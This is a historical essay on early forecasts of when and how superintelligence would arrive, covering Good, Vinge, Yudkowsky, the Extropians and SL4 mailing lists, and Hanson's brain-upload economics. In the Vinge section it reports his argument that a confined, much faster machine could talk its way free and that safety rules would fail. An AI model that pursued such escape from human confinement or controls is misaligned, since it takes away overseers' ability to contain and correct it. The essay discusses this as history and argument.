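# Early Predictions in the AI Risk Community of When, in What Form and by Whom Superintelligence Would Be Built

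## The questions and the forums where they were argued

A superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one, but from the 1960s on a small number of mathematicians, programmers, economists, philosophers and novelists tried to predict how it would come about. Many of them met on a few email lists in the 1990s. Their writings include dates, cost estimates and long arguments. Several of them later became the best-known people warning about AI.

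People in the early AI risk community disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive, what form it would take, and who would build it. It might be software on ordinary computers, special hardware, a network, a copied human brain, or an enhanced living brain. The builder might be a government, a university, a company, a charity with a handful of programmers, or nobody in particular. A forecaster's answer to one question affects the others. Someone who expects copied brains has to allow time for brain scanners to develop, and will tend to picture a large industry. If the forecaster expects a clever program instead, a small team could conceivably finish it next year, because nobody knows how much of the program is missing.

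Many of these writers called the expected upheaval the Singularity, but they used the word in different senses. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* spread the word, saw the creation of superhuman intellect as its essence. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, offered two other senses, the one period in history when technology advances fastest and the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* began with progress that becomes "infinitely fast". In most of the debates, the word meant the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

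### I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most accounts start with Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* came out in 1965, when he held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

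Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. Good thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

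The definition is stricter than the conclusion requires, since a machine that beat people only at designing machines could start the same process. The argument also leaves open how fast the machines would improve, and much of the later debate was about this. Progress could slow down or stop if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or accelerate sharply within days if each one makes the next easier.

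Good kept revising his date. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, collected four versions.

| Year of writing | What Good forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", in 20 years multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1979 (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
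| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

Where he named a central date, it lay between sixteen and twenty-four years ahead.

Good (1962) gave the reasoning behind the 1978 guess in a short book chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but spent only a million of those years on the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". This reasoning assumes that evolutionary time is a fair measure of engineering difficulty, which Good did not argue for. He estimated the cost at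 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. The figure was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites (input branches) each. He added that it might be too high, since electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

In 1962 Good suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might need brain-like networks trained much like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. By 1965 he believed the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". He imagined states as the builders. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he thought, the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, a possible route to world government. He ultimately wanted a single machine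 controlled by the United Nations. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he looked to specially bred men and women to produce the intelligence explosion instead.

Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. In the 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012, under the screen name lukeprog), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. His work combined urgency with worry, as discussion on the mailing lists would thirty years later.

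### The technologies behind the forecasts

Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation, first published in 1965, that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Futurists used the name more loosely, for a doubling of computing power per dollar every eighteen months to two years, and applied that rate to turn a guess about the brain's computing power into a date. Hibbert and colleagues started from the computers of 1998. They estimated the brain's computing power at 10^17 bits a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and a peak firing rate of 1,000 times a second. A hundred personal computers, which cost about as much as hiring one engineer, had a combined rate of 2 × 10^12 bits a second. Closing that 50,000-fold gap would take about sixteen doublings, or thirty-two years at two years each, which gives 2030. They reported 2035 as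 the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later the most prominent of those warning about AI, reached an earlier date by assuming a faster doubling and adding one step. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to a person whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, also put the brain at 10^17 operations a second, against 10^12 for the computers of the day. If computer speed doubled every eighteen months, computers would catch up in about twenty-five years. Yudkowsky reasoned that the researchers would then be computers themselves, so each doubling would take eighteen months of their own time, which would speed up with every doubling. In calendar time, the doublings would take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and the whole infinite series would add up to three years. He therefore predicted a Singularity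 in approximately 2025. Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". They were too optimistic because exponential growth does not continue unchecked (a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days), and too pessimistic because bacteria, unlike the researchers, cannot think.

Both calculations rest on the assumption that raw computing speed was the limiting factor. Gordon Worley, who edited the *Singularitarian FAQ* some time after 2000, thought that software was the key and that hardware mattered mainly for how fast things would go afterwards. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought the hardware was already good enough, in which case Moore's law would be of little use in predicting the date.

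Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. David Krieger, who wrote the answer on uploading in the Extropian FAQ, described a gradual version in which tiny computers replace the neurons one by one, with no break in consciousness. He expected uploaded minds to run hundreds to thousands of times faster than living brains. Intelligence amplification means raising a living brain's abilities with drugs, genetic changes, implants or close links to computers. The idea is old. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whom Muehlhauser quotes, foresaw a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and machines would do the routine work. Licklider thought the partnership might last ten years or five hundred before machines could do much of the thinking alone.

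Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous, is proposed machinery that would build objects, including copies of itself, atom by atom. People on these lists thought it would make most of the other technologies they discussed possible. Krieger expected it to supply computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the 1990s, and tools to examine a brain in enough detail to upload it. He thought it could arrive in as little as ten years, but guessed twenty or twenty-five. Any prediction of superintelligence that relied on nanotechnology also depended on this uncertain date.

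In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to far greater intelligence in hours to months; in a soft takeoff, this takes years or decades. Worley described a loop that would drive a hard takeoff, in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves to it, designs the next in half the time, and so on. Takeoff speed affects who ends up in charge. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) arranged the experts' disagreements as six nested questions. The question of whether a global hegemon would emerge appears only on the soft-takeoff branch. In a hard takeoff, whoever starts first may within weeks be too far ahead for anyone else to compete.

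### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropians were techno-optimists with a strong libertarian streak. Max More and Tom Morrow founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and it had published seventeen issues by 1996, with contributors including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientists Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, according to Reboil's *Extropy*. In 1990 More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute, which held conferences and hosted an email list, as *The Subculture* recounts. The Observer (1995) described a movement with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and interests ranging from Friedrich Hayek's economics to freezing the dead for later revival.

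The email list opened in 1991 and became the main meeting place. The announcement of a searchable archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, names among its members Drexler, Finney, Szabo, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Wei Dai, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Max More recalled in a comment published by Roots of Progress that the novelist Charles Stross drew the ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. The archive holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, roughly 45 a day. Most are about other subjects, such as Mars, cryonics, morality and politics.

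People who cared mainly about superintelligence started to split off from the Extropians list. In September 1998, in the thread *Singularity mailing list*, members were already advertising small lists on the nature of superintelligence and on ways of surviving the Singularity. In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as well as discuss it. He had heard three complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore promised to vet every subscriber and to lower the bar for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The charter excluded debate on "whether a future is desirable in principle", along with most philosophy, ethics and morality.

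The SL4 mailing list followed, with its first email sent on 6 February 2000, five months before the Singularity Institute was founded (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of the rationality community*). The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find an imagined future. Moderators kept the discussion on advanced topics, and Yudkowsky (2002) told newcomers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list. Worley, who was on the list, recalled one big argument in particular in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, over whether a human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and Worley eventually agreed, though others never did.

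According to *History of Less Wrong*, Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing together on a blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and early in 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of a community site, LessWrong, which drew some of its first users from SL4. Wei Dai was active on one forum after another, posting to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and to LessWrong from 2009, according to the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

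That continuity is a reason to treat the forecasts with caution. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI predictions in one large collection came from three groups, one of them "a tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s. They read the same books and each other's posts, so ten such people naming dates around 2030 is much weaker evidence than ten strangers doing so.

### Enthusiasts before they were worriers

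"AI risk community" is partly a later label. In the 1990s most of the people it covers wanted superintelligence to arrive soon. The Singularitarian charter stated the aim of reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky announced in a 1996 message that human history would end in less than thirty years, and he meant this as good news. The motive was humane, because if superintelligence would end disease and death, every year of delay meant more deaths.

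Worley's FAQ shows the attitude partway through its change. He reported that the chances of the Singularity going wrong were "currently seen as high", because nobody had experience in writing a general intelligence, let alone a friendly one. He still wanted the Singularity as soon *and* as safely as possible, to save millions of people from death, and he thought research would make it both nearer and safer.

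Scholars have since tried to explain the shift, which one essay describes in its title, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, sees it as a strategy in which the movement replaced its optimism with talk of safety and existential risk while still promoting the same technologies. The FAQ partly supports this account, since it contains both the worry and the promotion. But Worley was writing for people who already shared transhumanist ideas, so it is hard to see a public-relations motive in his warning. He later recalled losing an argument on SL4, which seems the more natural explanation, at least in his case.

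### What survives of the record

Much of the evidence is unusually good because archived posts carry names and dates, so readers can see what a person predicted in 1998 without relying on that person's memory. But the archives are incomplete. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the Extropians discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers and could not be released without everyone's permission. Wei Dai pointed out that the archive he had just put online contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Mostly fragments are available from the list's first five years. Wilson (1994) forwarded one of them, a table of statistics, to another mailing list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. It shows 24 messages from 21 people in a quiet week.

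The rest of the record is selective. Members of the Singularitarian list were to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the sender marked them public. The September 1998 debate on the Singularity is easiest to read in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), fifteen messages on the university web page of Hanson, who took part in the debate. Later readers have also looked mainly for people who became famous, so a good forecast by an obscure subscriber could easily remain unread among the 130,000 messages. For the early 1990s, the predictions that can be checked are mostly those that people chose to publish in *Extropy*, in books, and in papers such as Vinge's.

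## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He followed this with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He gave no date more specific than "soon" in it, though he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

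Vinge made his dated forecast ten years later at *Vision 21*, a March 1993 symposium on the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. NASA had asked him to speak, and he told the audience that the human era might have little more than thirty years left.

### The forecast and its dates

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicted that the human era would end shortly after. The body of the essay makes a slightly stronger claim, that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years, or by 2023. Vinge then gave a looser forecast in calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts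 had been promising such things for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely.

Vinge did not say how surprised he would be if the event fell outside his window. The window could be an 80% interval or a 95% one, so a reader scoring the forecast has to choose a confidence level. Because the window has an end date, the forecast is easier to check than most others of the time.

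The window is for the first greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge expected the upheaval to follow perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way and set off Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge thought Good had described this explosion correctly but had not faced its consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

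### What hardware does in the argument

Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He described an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where the participants mostly agreed that minds could run on something other than neurons but disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion.

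If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, so the first minority would expect parity around 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which puts parity at roughly 2042. The majority's range runs from 2002 to 2032. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is nearly the same, although the essay does not explicitly derive one from the other.

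Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought a human-equivalent mind running slowly on weaker hardware was possible but far-fetched. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software might take longer still, then AI alone could easily miss the 2030 end of his window. The forecast is more plausible when his other routes to superintelligence are included, because they start from human brains that already work.

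### The four routes

The route most people have in mind, computers that "wake up", requires both the hardware and the software just described. Vinge thought the awakening might surprise the researchers working on the AI project. In the essay, an imaginary researcher protests that "we were just tweaking some parameters". Vinge treated human-level AI as the hard part. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, he called the step from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones "only a small leap".

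**Large networks with their users.** In this scenario, connectivity, bandwidth, archives and computer speed would grow until the network and its users together amounted to a superhuman entity, without anyone having to invent a mind. Vinge saw a beginning in Usenet, the discussion system of the early Internet, whose "group mind" of volunteers already helped administrators keep complicated computers running. Smaller inventions would help, such as software that lets a team on a local network work better than its members do separately, with rules of order to keep the group's attention on the task. People around the world would do the work with no one in charge, and Vinge took the anarchy of the net's growth as evidence of its potential. Vinge thought this project was moving faster than any other in the essay and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

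In the version for *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) left out that last remark, perhaps only to save space, and kept just the judgment that progress on the Internet was fastest. But in notes added in 2003 and printed in a later anthology, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, wondered whether such a compound creature would be self-aware at all.

Vinge thought human-computer interfaces might become so close that users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Much of the work he proposed was ordinary computer science that a university department could start immediately, such as portable access to computers and networks, and decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, hoping this would do for such teams what admitting computers had done for AI.

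Connecting a computer directly to the nervous system was a much harder problem. Vinge thought artificial limbs were a good start because they had commercial value and engineers could already link nerves to silicon. A brain connection carrying even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and the brain might learn to use it without exact electrode placement. Tapping the optic nerve could provide about a million bits a second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the existing ones would be harder still. Vinge suggested having the connection in place while the brain was still forming, beginning with experiments on animal embryos. He expected no success from these in the first years, so this part of the route could hardly have contributed much by 2005.

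**Improved human biology.** Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge wrote almost nothing else about this route in 1993 and named no drug, gene or laboratory. It was the only route he did not then tie to computer hardware, but in 2003 he added that it also depended on hardware indirectly.

The essay became known as a prediction about AI, but superintelligence in Vinge's fiction had mostly come about by other means. Yudkowsky (1998) and Hal Finney discussed the fiction on a mailing list. Finney recalled that in *Marooned in Realtime* superintelligence seemed to come from technology that joined people into a group mind, and Yudkowsky added that the early stories were about enhanced intelligence. Yudkowsky thought Vinge had chosen enhancement for the sake of the story, because it is slow enough to allow a plot, and expected real superintelligence to come from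 AI.

### Do four routes make it more likely?

In 1993 Vinge gave the variety of routes to superintelligence as a further reason for confidence that it would be built, and Vinge (2010) called this variety one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the Singularity. The 2010 list kept AI, intelligence amplification and networks with their users, dropped improved biology as a separate entry, and added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. Hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on these routes, many without knowing that their work could contribute to superintelligence.

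The argument is sound, but its strength depends on whether the routes can fail independently. If each of the four had, for illustration, a 30% chance of working in time, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If all four would succeed or fail together, it would still be 30%. According to Vinge, all four depended to some degree on computer hardware, so the true figure should lie between the two. He also expected advances in AI to help with intelligence amplification and vice versa, which makes each route more likely to succeed but also makes their outcomes more closely linked.

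Having several routes also makes success harder to define. It is fairly clear what it would mean for a computer to outthink everyone, but less clear when a person with a computer becomes superhuman. In 1993, Vinge thought a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get a top score on any existing written intelligence test, but he did not claim that the Singularity had happened.

### The case for intelligence amplification

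Vinge called both networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, a wider use of the term than usual, and thought it "very likely" a much easier route than pure AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so a builder can add to what is there, whereas an AI researcher must first find out what a mind is and then construct all of it. Vinge offered two conjectural precedents from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is the great driving force in evolution.

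Vinge complained that people working on networks and interfaces did not see that their field was as profound, and as potentially wild, as AI. He thought they might choose different projects if they did. He did not want less money for AI.

He had also hoped to show that IA was safer, but admitted that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers IA for its safety, and Vinge's later answer was only partial. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) argued that IA might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. This might not slow the transition, but it could leave room for some thought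 and control. Together with the Internet, IA could also bring very large numbers of people into the deliberation. He thought nobody could ban secret military work on IA, so the remedy was to encourage public work and spread the benefits as widely as possible.

### Competition, and whether anyone could prevent it

Vinge considered ways in which the Singularity might be impossible, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, in his view, that a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first.

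Vinge argued that neither confinement nor built-in rules would make superhuman machines safe. K. Eric Drexler had proposed confining the machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for a year in about half a minute of the masters' time, and would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in kind, as a human's is better than a dog's, and a thousand years of fast thinking would probably not bring a dog to any human insight. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than machines without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous models.

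Vinge therefore had no particular winner in mind. The pressure he described acts on companies and armies alike, and a government that held back would only lose its place to another. In the 2005 talk, he sketched three ways a hard takeoff might begin: as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), or as the climax of a military arms race. He feared the arms race most. In the 2003 notes, he imagined two nations with rival "manhattan projects" for superhuman power, with the equivalent of decades of espionage squeezed into the last few hours and all human judgment given up along the way.

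Vinge asserted that prohibition must fail but gave little argument for it. The claim would be most convincing if the work were cheap and easy to hide, which he did not try to show. Governments could much more easily find a project that needed the largest computers in the world. Vinge thought people could still influence what happened. They would start the process and could make things happen in ways "less inimical than others", though he was unsure how. They would have time to experiment and plan in a soft takeoff, but almost none in a hard one, which Vinge put at a few hundred hours.

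### "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

The 1993 essay already described how the Singularity might fail to happen, mainly because of hardware limits. If neurons were far more powerful than most people believed, machines might stay too weak to automate the design of better machines. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. Ten years later, Vinge decided that this passage had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that even if computers became powerful enough, people might be unable to organize the parts into anything superhuman.

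Vinge expressed the worry as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system (*E*) rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware (*H*), or *E* = *k* log *H*. If *H* doubles every two years, *E* grows by a fixed amount in that time, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what programs can do. When Vinge put the rule to critics in 1998, he conceded that it was a bungle as stated, because it includes no measure of how effective software is. By the time of *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the rule had become part of a full scenario, which Vinge (2005) called "Legacy Software Forever".

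Vinge (2007) discusses a future without the Singularity at greatest length in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given on 15 February 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. Long-term planning is pointless if nobody can foresee anything past the Singularity, so Vinge supposed that it never came and described what would happen instead. This "Age of Failed Dreams", as he called it, begins with software projects that try to use increasingly powerful hardware and fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failure. Attempts at total automation do worst. For example, human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once.

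The failures then spread back to the hardware. Customers who cannot exploit faster chips stop buying them, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Research in materials science then stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers to support it. Simple, regular devices such as data storage keep improving longest, which leaves the world with superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases that nobody has the software to use properly. Strong AI and nanotechnology's general assemblers never arrive, and in 2040 old nerds wander about their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

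Some of this had a basis in current events. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the evening, mentions huge software projects that had failed at the FBI, the tax service and air traffic control. But these failures are weak evidence by themselves, since some software projects at large organizations would fail whether or not the Singularity was coming.

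Vinge offered a better sign to watch for, which was how software is written. In the Age of Failed Dreams, writing software remains a branch of engineering, with people specifying what each part should do. Vinge had told the USENIX audience in 2005 that on the way to a Singularity, programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching. The programs would waste far more computing power than the worst software of 2005, and the source of the waste would be hard to find.

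The talk considered alternatives to the Singularity, but Vinge said at the outset that it was still the most likely outcome for the near future, leaving aside catastrophes. In the Long Now Foundation's account, he named AI as the driving force, and there was less sign of his 1993 preference for amplified humans. He doubted that the machines would exterminate humanity, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep people around as a backup. When someone asked how long AIs would be smart enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, "About four hours."

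In July 2010 Vinge told a conference on applied AI that he stood by his predicted window of 2005 to 2030. Computers had reached a quadrillion operations a second and seemed to be on Moravec's schedule. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting".

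## Robin Hanson's case for copied human brains, 1994 onward

Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence did not include uploading. A year after his essay, Robin Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, that uploads might well arrive before human-level AI. Hanson, later a professor of economics at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research, which left him with the impression that designing an intelligent system from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people would ever attempt. He asked in the article what would follow if that impression was right. Vinge, Moravec, Szabo and Finney commented on drafts, and many of the discussions behind the article took place on the Extropians list.

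Hanson called the scenario "rather likely" but gave no date for it. He thought its consequences were unusually easy to foresee, because they would be much the same whatever else had changed by then.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson expected computers to match the brain's power before anyone knew how to program them to think, because computers were getting more powerful every year while understanding of the brain grew slowly. He suspected that the hardware of 1994 might already be enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. In that case only the software was missing, and every human brain contains a working example of it.

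To copy that software, researchers would first learn to model the brain's small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each model would only have to predict how a unit's state changes in response to the signals it receives. The researchers would then take a particular brain apart, record the type, state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs much as the original person did. Hanson was confident that good enough models exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances. This resilience is important because no scan or model will be exact.

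Hanson compared copying a brain to "porting" a program, or moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without knowing how it works, whereas building an AI is like rewriting the program from scratch. In a Scientific American interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he listed three technologies that copying requires: cheap computers, scans that capture the brain's fine structure and chemistry, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. None of the three was good enough yet, but he thought all of them probably would be within roughly a century. By contrast, he said in a TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, that reaching human-level AI by accumulating better software "may take centuries".

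Forecasters can measure progress on each of the three technologies that uploads require, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much work remains to build an AI. This makes uploads easier to forecast, but it does not show that they will come first, because the remaining work on AI may turn out to be small.

### What Hanson expected to follow

A new upload would be no smarter than the person scanned, but it could run faster and be copied many times, so at first it would be what Vinge called "weakly superhuman". In one example, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second to run at normal speed and that engineers can build nanomechanical computers. An upload could then have a human-shaped body 7 millimeters tall, with a brain that ran about 260 times faster than a living one and consumed about 16 watts. It would glow in air, or could live underwater to keep cool.

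Hanson thought copying would have the most dramatic effects. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to be copied as long as each copy would find life worth living. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy needs $10,000 a year to live and $5,000 a year to repay the loan that bought its brain and body. Another copy can support itself as long as contract lawyers earn more than $15,000, so copying continues until the wage falls to about that level. Most of the other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

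Hanson argued that a handful of willing uploads could be copied to fill a whole profession, because the copies would need no childhood or schooling. In trades where no upload had training, investors could pay to train one and then copy it. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

Hanson expected wages per head to fall but total wealth to rise. A human worker takes about twenty years to grow up, but an upload economy could add workers as fast as factories built hardware for them. Growth would then depend mainly on how quickly people could arrange loans and find useful work for the new uploads. Market interest rates would also rise as uploads moved to faster hardware and earned returns correspondingly faster.

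Hanson also expected human values to change. Natural selection has had little time to act on modern people, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations. But uploads could go through many generations of copying in a short time, and copies would inherit their values almost perfectly. The uploads that spread would be capable people who accepted low wages and valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay. Uploads who made copies because they liked having them would multiply at first but lose out in the long run to those who copied only when it was profitable.

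Hanson expected these changes to hurt people who lived on their wages and benefit those with broad investments, so he advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, and even to look for ways to sell part of their future earnings. He argued that, with the right loans, laws and investments, almost everyone could end up richer. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because many people own little besides their ability to work, and Hanson himself admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, although the average upload would be poorer than the people receiving the money.

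### Why this points to markets

In Hanson's scenario, lenders, hardware makers, scanning firms and families of copies trade with one another. The first successful project would have a valuable product, but someone would have to buy another computer for each further copy. The first upload would also have no special talent for redesigning itself, because nobody, including the upload, would understand how its mind worked. Hanson described this kind of transition as the most likely form of takeoff in *Emulations Go Foom*, written in November 2008 during a debate with Yudkowsky about whether a single team could pull far ahead.

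Hanson wrote that if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He thought delay would worsen this concentration, because hardware would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads would start out faster and easier to copy. He therefore wanted to speed up uploading research. He also thought a ban would fail unless every country joined it, and perhaps even then.

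Hanson did not expect uploads to seize power, comparing the idea to short people revolting overnight and killing all the tall ones. He argued that groups living and working among everyone else seldom revolt, while segregated groups do so more often. So he proposed letting uploads work, borrow and lend like anybody else, and thought the same applied to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

### The 2008 roadmap

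Hanson had said little about how much scanning and computing copying a brain would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to work this out in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 130-page technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007, which Hanson attended along with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and nanotechnology.

Like Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom started from the idea that a complete record of the brain's parts and the rules by which they change would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody could explain how the parts produce intelligence. But they added that researchers would need some understanding of brain function to recognize which data matter and to test whether an emulation works.

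Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. A coarse model needs little computing power but a deep understanding of what each module does, while a fine one needs an enormous computer but only basic physics and chemistry. They wrote that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning a level below which the details can be summarized without changing what happens above. Computers have this property, so a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip.

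In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would require detail at levels 4 to 6, which would need scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The estimates below are for emulating a human brain in real time on a $1 million computer.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
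|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, connections and firing | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
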